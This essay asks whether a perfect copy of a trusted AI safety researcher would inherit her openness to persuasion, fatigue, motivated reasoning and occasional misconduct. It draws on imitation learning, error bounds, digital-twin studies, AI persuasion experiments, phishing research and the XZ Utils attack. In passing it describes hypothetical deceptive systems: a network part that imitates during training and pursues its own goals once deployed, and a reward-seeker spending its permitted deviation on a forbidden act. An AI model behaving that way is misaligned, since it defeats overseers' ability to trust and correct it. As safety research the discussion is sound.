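# Would a perfect copy of a trusted person inherit that person's weaknesses?

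## What does it mean to trust a perfect copy of a person?

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) would have software imitate a particular person whom others already trust. The imitation would usually do alignment research, which studies how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend and how to tell whether a given system does. People have far more practice judging one another than judging machines, so a machine that behaves exactly like a trustworthy colleague sounds like a good place to start. But even trustworthy colleagues have bad days and blind spots, and occasionally one cheats, so an exact imitation would presumably have the same failings.

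### Why anyone would want copies

The case for handing alignment research to machines is mostly about time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely could take a huge amount of hard work. That work may also have to happen fast, because AI labour could speed up the development of still more capable AI. Human researchers are slow and scarce. If safety work depends on them while capability work does not, they will probably run out of time.

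Carlsmith proposes aiming first for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence could build this AI first and then have its help. People who could never build an aligned superintelligence alone might still manage it with that help.

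But somebody has to judge what the automated researcher produces. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable for experimental work, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, because they already disagree about which alignment research is good. When the work comes from a human colleague, the reader also has decent evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just trying to please, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

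If managers know how a researcher works, they seem to know something about how her copy produced every page, including the pages that nobody can check. This is a large part of the appeal of using a copy, and it depends heavily on what the managers really know about her.

### Three ways to copy somebody

Here, "the original" means the person whom the software imitates. The software is a perfect copy if, for every situation *s* and every action *a*, it has the same probability of taking *a* in *s* as the original does. The definition uses probabilities because people don't always act the same way in the same situation. If the original would overlook a certain bug one time in ten, so would the copy, though perhaps on different occasions. A situation includes everything that affects the original's behavior, such as what she remembers and how long she has been awake.

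The most direct way to copy a person is to train a model to predict her behaviour. Developers collect records of what she did in many different circumstances, adjust the model until it predicts her actions well, and then let it do whatever it predicts she would do. Even if the model matches her recorded behaviour well, it may not match what she would do in circumstances the record doesn't cover.

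A second route uses a general model to predict a researcher's output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor of the world that receives information only through a "camera", the process that gathers its training text. Given an observation, the model predicts what else the camera would show. For example, a user might give it an observation of a researcher starting a project and get back a prediction of the results a year later. To predict those results accurately, the model has to infer what the researcher would have done in the meantime.

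Trusting the answer means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, and the user can't simply stipulate who that is. Users control what the model observes, but they can't directly control the facts behind those observations. Putting the researcher's name at the top of a page makes it likelier that the model will predict her, but it could also predict a student imitating her or another AI system writing under her name. The prediction can also be wrong because the model has little information about the person. Hubinger and colleagues imagine such a model observing Evan Hubinger move away from the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, when in fact he grew up in the Bay.

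The last route is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical copy made by simulating a particular person's brain in detail. An emulation would reproduce the processes that produce the person's behaviour, so it should match the person more closely in unfamiliar circumstances than a model trained only on the behaviour. Carlsmith classes it as a form of enhanced human labour. It appeals to him because it might have human-like values by default, whereas developers of other AI systems have to learn how to instil them. He supports cautious work on it but worries that it would arrive too late unless developers hold back the rest of AI for a good while.

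None of these routes has produced a perfect copy of a person. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and language models imitate individual people only roughly. The perfect copy is a limiting case, like a frictionless surface in mechanics. Assuming a perfect copy rules out every error of imitation, so any remaining problem must come from the person or from the circumstances in which the copy runs. Real imitations would have these problems as well as their own errors.

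### Christiano's plan

A single copy of a careful person is no more capable than that person, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to build a more capable system from many copies. Someone who receives a hard question breaks it into smaller ones and gives each to a copy of herself. The copies may do the same, until the questions are small enough to answer directly, and each copy returns its answer to whoever asked. OpenAI gave the example of defending a computer network, where one helper considers attacks on the servers, another considers attacks on the routers, and a third considers how the two might interact. At the lowest level, someone only has to decide whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Beth Barnes, who has worked on such schemes, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one idea of a good answer is the answer a human would give after more thought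 and with more resources, and that a supply of copies to consult is one way to make that idea specific. Christiano called the idealised arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In practice, developers would approximate it by training a model to imitate a person who has helpers, making that model the new helper, and repeating the process. Every judgement in the idealised version comes from the same person, and Christiano's hopes for it assumed somebody suitably prudent and wise.

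### Two meanings of "I trust her"

Suppose a senior researcher at an AI company has spent twelve years testing unreleased models for dangerous behaviour. She has access to systems that would be very valuable to a thief, and her managers say they trust her. They might mean that she is disposed to be honest and careful almost anywhere. Or they might mean that she will act well in her current job, where colleagues read her code and she has a career to lose. Everything she has done in those twelve years fits both claims, and her managers have never had to decide which one they mean.

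Philosophers have tried to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* describes a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on fear of the new security guards to deter another poisoner. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. For her, trusting someone means depending on their good will, which makes betrayal possible. Depending on a person's habits or fears is only reliance. For example, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular walks, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down by him.

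Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, argues that the motive is self-interest. On his account, I trust you when you value our continuing relationship enough to want to keep it, because you then have your own reasons to look after my interests. He calls this encapsulated interest. He accepts that people sometimes trust because of another's character or moral commitments, but he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common. If he is right, much of the managers' trust in their researcher depends on her wanting to stay on good terms with them.

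Both accounts have met objections, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry. One objection to Hardin's account describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He has an interest in continuing the relationship and serves most of their interests, so he seems to pass Hardin's test, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier's critics reply that people often trust strangers without presuming good will. The dispute is still open, but we don't need to settle it to answer the copying question. Whether the researcher's motive for honesty would still operate if her surroundings changed matters more than which motive it is.

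Trustworthiness here means a person's own disposition to act honestly and carefully, whether it comes from good will, conscience or some other source. It differs from good conduct under outside checks, even when an observer can't tell the two apart. Outside checks are anything outside the person that detects, corrects or punishes bad conduct, such as colleagues, audits, reputation and the law.

In a working organisation the two are hard to separate. Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, lists people whose job is to keep others honest, such as auditors, examiners and the police, and asks whether they are trustworthy themselves. She argues that all guarantees are incomplete, so even elaborate measures against betrayal must eventually rest on trust. The checks on the researcher are therefore only as good as the colleagues who carry them out. Checks also make it harder to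 judge the researcher's own trustworthiness. If every change she makes needs a second signature, a spotless record may mean that she is scrupulous or just well supervised.

Now suppose the company makes a perfect copy of her and runs it on a rented server outside the organisation, where it works through safety problems alone. The copy has her honesty and care, because it has all her dispositions. But it has no colleagues nearby, and it may have no career to protect.

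Hardin's account gives the managers the least reason to trust the copy. The copy remembers valuing its place at the company, but an instance that will run for one afternoon has no continuing relationship to preserve, and it may well know this. Baier's account seems to give them more reason, since good will is part of the person and would be copied with her. But the researcher's good will was towards people who treated her as a colleague. The copy might feel differently about people who switch it on and off, even if the copying were perfect, because the researcher might feel the same in its place.

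Perhaps none of this would matter. Some people behave just as well when nobody is watching and they have nothing at stake, and she may be one of them. But her managers can't tell from her record, because she earned all of it inside the company. A perfect copy does what she would do in its position, and nobody has ever seen her there.

### Four weaknesses

Honesty is also only part of what the managers need from her. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill proposes asking whether people are competent, honest and reliable, and she wants the question put about particular respects and not about the person as a whole. The researcher may be an excellent judge of whether a model is safe to release and a poor judge of a stranger's story. A thoroughly honest person can still fail at the work, and four weaknesses matter most for a copy:

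- Openness to persuasion. A clever argument, or a lie that she has no means of checking, could lead her to do something she would normally refuse.
- Fatigue. After enough hours she misses errors that she would have caught in the morning.
- Motivated reasoning. When she wants a result to be true, she goes easier on the evidence for it, usually without noticing.
- Misconduct. Careful people with good records do occasionally falsify, conceal or steal, and they know at the time that it is wrong.

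## Why would an exact copy be as trustworthy as the person and no more?

Everybody has those four weaknesses to some degree. The argument that a perfect copy would have them to exactly the same degree as the original is short:

1. In some of the situations that her job could put her in, the researcher would do something careless or dishonest with a probability above zero.
2. In every situation, a perfect copy takes each action with the same probability as she does.
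3. How far managers can trust anyone with a job depends on what that person would do in the situations the job could bring.
4. So managers can trust a perfect copy with a job exactly as far as they could trust her with it, if the job would put both of them in the same situations.

The first claim is true of practically everyone, and the second is true by definition of a perfect copy. Someone who agrees with Baier might reject the third, because Baier thinks trust depends on good will and not just on behaviour. But "what that person would do" includes what the researcher would do if she were offered a bribe, or if she were sure that nobody would ever find out. If two agents would act alike even in those cases, a difference in their motives might disappoint the managers but couldn't harm them.

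The condition about situations matters more. The argument compares the copy with the researcher as she would be in the copy's position, not as she is at her desk.

Many copies that each fail at the same rate as the original will produce more failures in total. Suppose the person makes ten risky decisions a week and gets one in a thousand badly wrong, which is about one bad decision every two years. A thousand copies working at her pace would together make about ten bad decisions a week, although each copy is exactly as trustworthy as she is.

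### Who accepts the argument

People usually rely on the reassuring half of the conclusion, that the copy would be no worse than the person. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, grants in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the same alignment properties as the human. He thinks this is a real advantage over training an AI to produce results that people approve of. Suppose developers reward a system for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can check whether the program works, but they can't easily tell whether it does anything else. Yudkowsky imagines one that also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer wouldn't write such a program, because the programmer wouldn't.

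Yudkowsky says he would be more or less content for someone to hand Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe", because he expects either man would hand them back. That is a judgement about how two particular people would act in a position nobody has ever held. The copying argument only extends that judgement to their copies, so if he is wrong about Shulman, he is also wrong about Shulman's copy.

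He doubts that anyone will have an exact imitation in time. He argues that it would be easier to build a Go program that beats the old master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore already be dangerously capable, and developers would have to trust it to do the imitating. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped to keep imperfect imitations safe by having a smarter overseer examine how they reach their answers.

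Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind also reasoned, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), that an agent which imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned. They discussed imitation as an alternative to their own proposal and thought it might produce useful research assistants. One of their reservations was that "even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source". They were writing about skill, but the same limit applies to honesty and care. They acknowledged that imitators sometimes outperform the people they imitate by working faster and more consistently. An imitator without the researcher's occasional lapses would be a better colleague than she is, but it wouldn't be a perfect copy of her.

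In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter say they think an advanced imitator of humans is very unlikely to seize control of humanity and then let everyone die. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human, they argue, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people.

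Most of their paper responds to six stories in which it happens anyway. In one of them, a part of the network with its own goals imitates people faithfully during training so that training won't change it, then pursues those goals once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a part would only pass on the work of whichever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so further training should turn it into something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

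All six stories are about systems that turn out to be bad copies. If the copy is perfect, only the historical premise matters, and it's weaker than it looks. Plenty of people have wanted far more power than they got. They may have failed to take over the world only because they lacked the means, and a person who could run as thousands of fast instances would have means that nobody has had before. Managers also want much more from a safety researcher than that she won't cause human extinction.

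### How close is close enough?

If exact imitation can't be achieved, the effects of small errors matter. Mathematicians can measure these errors by the total variation distance between the person and the copy. In a given situation, the person and the copy may differ in how likely they are to do something in a particular set of actions, such as all the ways of falsifying a result. The total variation distance is the largest such difference in probability over all possible sets of actions.

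Now suppose that this distance is at most ε in every situation within some range. Let *p* be the person's probability of a bad act and *q* the copy's. Then

*p* − ε ≤ *q* ≤ *p* + ε.

Bad acts are one set of actions, and ε is at least as large as the difference between the person's and the copy's probabilities for any set, so their probabilities of acting badly in a given situation differ by at most ε. If both face the same mix of situations, averaging preserves this bound, and their overall rates of bad acts also differ by at most ε.

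For example, if the person falsifies one result in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the copy falsifies between 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000. The guarantee gets much worse when the copy is less exact or the failure is rarer:

| Largest error (ε) | Copy's failures per 1,000, if the person fails once in 1,000 | Copy's failures per million, if the person fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 to 11 | 0 to 10,001 |
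| 1 in 1,000 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 101 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If ε is 1 in 10,000, a copy could do something a hundred times as often as the original and still satisfy the bound, provided the original almost never does it. Unfortunately, a trusted person almost never commits the acts that worry people most, such as stealing a dangerous model.

The bound also doesn't limit which mistakes the copy makes, so all of the permitted error could fall on a single terrible act. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied systems that seek reward while staying close to a trusted policy. They warn that total variation distance would be a bad measure of closeness even if developers had a perfect imitation of that policy to compare against. A reward-seeking system could use all of its permitted deviation on whichever forbidden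 act brings the most reward.

They prefer a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the ratio between two probabilities and so heavily penalises doing something the trusted person would almost never do. This divergence has a different value in each direction, and ordinary imitation training controls the wrong one. Training penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to something the person did, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something she would never do. Suppose she never falsifies results and the copy does so once in 10,000 times. The copy still spreads 0.9999 of its probability over the things she does, so its average penalty rises by only about 0.0001 (the negative logarithm of 0.9999). The divergence in the other direction, which is the one that matters for safety, is infinite because her probability of falsifying results is zero.

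Small errors can also add up over a long task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that errs at a rate of ε per action in situations the person herself gets into. Over a task of *T* steps, it may make as many as *T*²ε errors on average. The chance of at least one slip grows roughly as *T*ε, and after the first slip the imitator may be in a situation she would never have reached, where it could err at every remaining step. With 100 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, it could average up to one error per task, compared with one per hundred tasks if slips didn't lead to further errors.

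The bound gives no information once the copy faces situations in which ε is not a valid limit. One remedy is for the copy to ask the person. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed keeps several models of how she behaves. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the plausible models gives it. The probability left over is the chance that it asks her instead, so when the models agree, it mostly acts alone. They simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for fussy clients, and in 20 runs the imitator consulted her about 490 times in 32,768 time steps without losing a client. They also proved that if an event would have been unlikely had the person acted throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be when the imitator acts.

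Even this guarantee takes the person as its standard. The last row of the table shows why a perfect copy would be no more trustworthy than she is. As ε falls to zero, the copy's failure rate approaches hers, so a developer who removed every copying error would still have a system that falsified one result in 1,000. An inexact copy with an ε of 1 in 1,000 might do better and never falsify anything. But to make sure that the copying errors improved the system's conduct, the developer would need some standard of good conduct other than what the person does, and would then be relying on that standard as well as on her.

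### Human safety problems

The person may fail in ways that nobody, including her, has seen. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks researchers have been slow to notice how closely people resemble the machines they worry about. Machine learning systems often perform badly on data unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of such problems. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

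He imagines that you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May you shut it down? Does it help if you save the game first, even if you never mean to resume it? What if other computers are running identical copies of the same creatures? Moral instincts that formed among ordinary people and animals may be no guide here. Refusing to shut down the game isn't automatically safe either, because keeping it running could use resources that would have done more good elsewhere.

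He also worries about deliberate attacks. Someone who wants to change a person's values can try many approaches and check which one worked. A defender has a harder job, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the analogy is weaker than it seems. People have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuitions, and by reasoning they should often be able to notice that something is odd. Reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, whereas current machine learning models can fail on inputs very close to the ones they learned from. Dai accepted that reasoning and intuition act as checks on each other. But both can go wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and he doubted that they would withstand something that searched for weaknesses much harder than other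 humans do. Shah agreed, on balance, that there are probably arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. He hoped that training could rid the people who supervise AI of such problems.

Christiano didn't dispute that some inputs make people behave badly. He disagreed with Dai mostly about priorities, because he thought it more valuable to work on making AI systems that try to do what their operators want. For his own plan, he expected to train the people involved, but he thought most of their flaws would remain, so he also expected to use them in ways that could tolerate those flaws.

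None of them suggests that copying would help, and a perfect copy would have all of these flaws. It would probably also run into more of them, because waking up as software and finding that thousands of others share your memories is far from ordinary human experience. Dai has suggested that a copy in familiar and supportive surroundings might be safer than the person outside, but that improvement would come from the surroundings rather than the copying.

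*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a wider range of dangers, mainly from language models that learn from almost everyone's writing. Such a model can imitate many sorts of people depending on its prompt, and its operators can't anticipate every prompt. Copying one carefully chosen person would avoid much of this danger, as long as the model kept imitating only that person.

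Bengio and colleagues' other objections apply to a copy of anyone. People have goals, usually including staying alive, and they sometimes deceive each other just to avoid an argument. They think that human instincts and moral flaws could be a serious danger in a system that can run many instances of itself and pass information between them quickly. They also point out that predicting what someone would say is different from finding out what is true. Telling an imitator to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because people given that instruction still lie and make mistakes. If the researcher's copy reports that a model is safe to release, the managers have learned what she would say, and she might be wrong.

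Cohen co-wrote both this warning and the argument that imitation probably won't cause human extinction. The two positions are compatible because an adviser can be quite untrustworthy without endangering humanity.

### How exact are today's imitations?

Researchers often call a model that answers questions as a particular person a "digital twin". In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, results revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys and behavioural experiments. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then answered as each of them. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, the model matched the person's answers 60.4% of the time when given only demographic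 facts, and 72.8% when given the interview and other survey answers. A different model, which the team trained further on other participants' answers, reached 75.2%. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

These figures give a rough lower bound on ε. When asked again, the person repeats their first answer 79.5% of the time, and the twin gives that same answer 72.8% of the time. The total variation distance between them must therefore be at least 6.7 percentage points on average, which is 670 times the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example. The true distance could be much larger, because the twin's answers might differ from the person's in ways that this comparison misses.

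Raw agreement also overstates how well a twin predicts a person, because people give similar answers to many questions. To correct for this, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average answer to each question and measured how well twins predicted each person's deviation from it. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, and about 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average answer predicted individuals better than the twins did. Further training on human answers made the two models they checked worse at recovering the specific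 part.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The revised study by Park and colleagues used a newer model than those Ahn and colleagues tested, and its best-informed twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation only 64% of the time, so they reflected something specific to the individual. They did worse on economic games, in which the participants had a financial stake. However much interview or survey material the prompted twins were given, they predicted a person's choices no better than the average choice did. This failure is worrying because what people do with money at stake is closer to the conduct that matters here than what they say about their attitudes.

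The twins also chose more like a textbook maximiser of earnings than people did. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had found similar "hyper-rationality" across 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared its answers to new questions with that person's. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answering scores 0.629, these twins scored 0.748, while the same model with no personal information scored 0.734. Across participants, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20.

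The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. The twins tended to know the right answer when their originals didn't, and they didn't reproduce some common irrational habits. They also predicted people less well on questions where one answer was more socially respectable, and they seemed to lean towards that answer. Such a twin could appear more careful and honest than the person. Managers who interviewed it might mistake its good manners for hers, and they wouldn't know how it behaved in situations where she cuts corners.

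Conversation is easier to imitate. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a clone of one of the authors from ten years of that author's personal messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the clone together for up to ten minutes about problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. They identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. That result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but with so few rounds the study could only have detected a large difference.

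A copy can fool a person's friends and still be far from perfect. Yudkowsky considered this kind of near-copy in 2018 and thought that an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. An imitation that people merely couldn't tell from a human would offer no protection against flaws they can't detect. A clone has no opportunity in the elephant problem to falsify a result or approve a dangerous model.

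A more relevant test would look at professional judgement. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends testing a professional's twin on cases its builders have held back, where the real person made or assessed a decision from comparable information. Existing studies cover only parts of such a test. For the safety researcher, the cases might be old decisions about whether to release a model. They would have to include some she got wrong, because an exact copy would be about as likely to get them wrong again.

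## How easily can a careful expert be persuaded or deceived?

A safety researcher has to be persuadable. If a colleague shows her that one of her tests misses the behaviour she designed it to catch, she should stop relying on the test, and a copy of her that ignored the colleague would be worse at the job. But being persuadable may also make her easier to mislead with a bad argument.

### Argument and manipulation

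A rough way to tell sound argument from manipulation is to ask whether the same method would have worked if the conclusion were false. Someone who checks every line of a proof is hard to convince of a false theorem. Flattery and invented statistics work about as well for a false conclusion as for a true one, so they are manipulation. Most real persuasion falls in between. A lobbyist who says only true things but leaves out everything on the other side could support many false conclusions this way, though not all.

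The researcher can't easily apply this test to herself. She would need an independent way to check whether the conclusion is true, and she is usually listening to the argument because she doesn't have one. She also can't rely on how the conversation feels. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims in thousands of conversations in which a person or an AI system tried to change somebody's mind. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

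AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier work in which a chatbot gave believers evidence against their particular theory, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. That looks like the kind of persuasion we want. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and presumably many of them felt better informed too.

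### Experiments on the public

People can resist deception to some extent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how well they do so. They recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. The human persuaders also earned money for success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help.

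| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude's honest arguments therefore removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, and its dishonest arguments removed about 22% of the correct answers. By this measure, its honest arguments were roughly twice as effective as its dishonest ones. The human persuaders were less effective than Claude both at correcting people and at deceiving them. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, did no better than the human persuaders overall but was still better at deception.

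Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so experiments on them mostly measure how far people move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept roughly two-fifths of the change.

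The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out disagreeing. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up didn't increase its effect.

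In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. One group was elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI exceeded that by 5.9. The researchers then coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but this narrowed the gap only slightly.

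The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before each reply. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 when it wrote almost 300 words at a time with almost no delay. A researcher who insisted on reading slowly and checking each claim before going on to the next might therefore be much safer than these listeners, although nobody in the experiment tried that.

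AI also got people to act. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring about elections than about the safety researcher, because even a brief error could do harm if she made it when approving the model. The size of the effects also depends on the setting. Studies comparing AI with human persuaders have disagreed widely, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to context.

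### Are experts harder to move?

Most people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the question and little to lose by changing their answer, whereas a safety researcher knows her subject and has a reputation to protect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But this is a difference between two kinds of persuader, so we can't tell from it how far either of them moved well-informed people. These experiments also didn't test whether a specialist could be talked out of a professional judgement.

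There is some evidence that experts can be very stubborn. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Eleven were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried specialist for 31.

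The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement was only partly due to argument, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk. Each group understood the other's case and could summarise it well. The institute traced much of the disagreement to deeper differences, such as how quickly they thought the world usually changes and how far they trusted a long theoretical argument.

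If the safety researcher is like these people, a clever stranger probably won't change her views in an afternoon. But the two groups still disagreed by a factor of more than 150 at the end, so at least one of them was probably far off, even after hearing the other side's best case. Stubbornness can keep an expert from accepting good arguments as well as bad ones. Academics who run joint studies with their opponents seem a little more flexible. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them reported some change of belief and 24% reported none, while most of the rest said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory.

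The forecasters were also arguing with honest opponents who wanted to understand them, and an attacker might argue differently. Both groups expected a change of mind among their peers to be strong evidence about the risk, probably because it would mean that something surprising had come to light. It is sensible to learn from colleagues this way, but it gives an attacker a reason to invent colleagues who have changed their minds.

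### Trained staff and phishing

Often an attacker doesn't need to change anyone's opinions. A phishing email, which appears to come from a legitimate sender, works if the reader clicks on a link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation sent them a fake phishing email each month for eight months. About a fifth of the employees, chosen at random, received no training when they clicked. The others saw one of four kinds of training page.

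Training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Employees who had recently finished their required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. One likely reason is that people ignored the training pages. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds.

The choice of email made far more difference than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. So how easily a person is deceived depends on the message. An employee who ignores an email about his password may still open one about his holidays, and an attacker can keep sending different emails until one interests the employee. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after one month to 56% after eight.

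Clicking on a link is a small lapse that takes a busy person seconds. The safety researcher would presumably think for longer before approving a model, but a lot of her work is routine too, and an attacker could target that part.

### The XZ Utils affair

An attacker can also earn an expert's trust slowly. XZ Utils is free file-compression software that many versions of the Linux operating system use. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, had worked on it since the 2000s as an unpaid hobby. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Russ Cox (2024) pieced together what happened to Collin from public emails and the project's records.

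In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. More followed, and they still look fine in hindsight. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's changes were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anybody was still maintaining a related version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow. He said that Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future.

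The emails became nastier. In June, Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health problems and some other things had limited what he could do, and he reminded everyone that this was an unpaid hobby. Kumar accused him of choking his own project. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's mental health, but that the community wanted more, and he suggested handing part of the work to somebody else. About a week later, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

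Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities used to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Many of the email addresses in the campaign have never turned up anywhere else on the internet.

By the end of 2022, Tan had permission to change the software directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), had earned the trust of Collin and the project's other developers. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and did almost another year of mostly ordinary work. In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in a new release. On some Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. In March, commenters using new names urged Debian, a popular version of Linux, to adopt the release. Collin seems to have suspected nothing, and had just proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of related code in Linux itself.

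Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who didn't work on XZ Utils, found the backdoor while investigating a slowdown in a test version of Debian, where remote logins were using more processing power than they should have. He reported it on 28 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then, few people had installed an infected release except on test systems.

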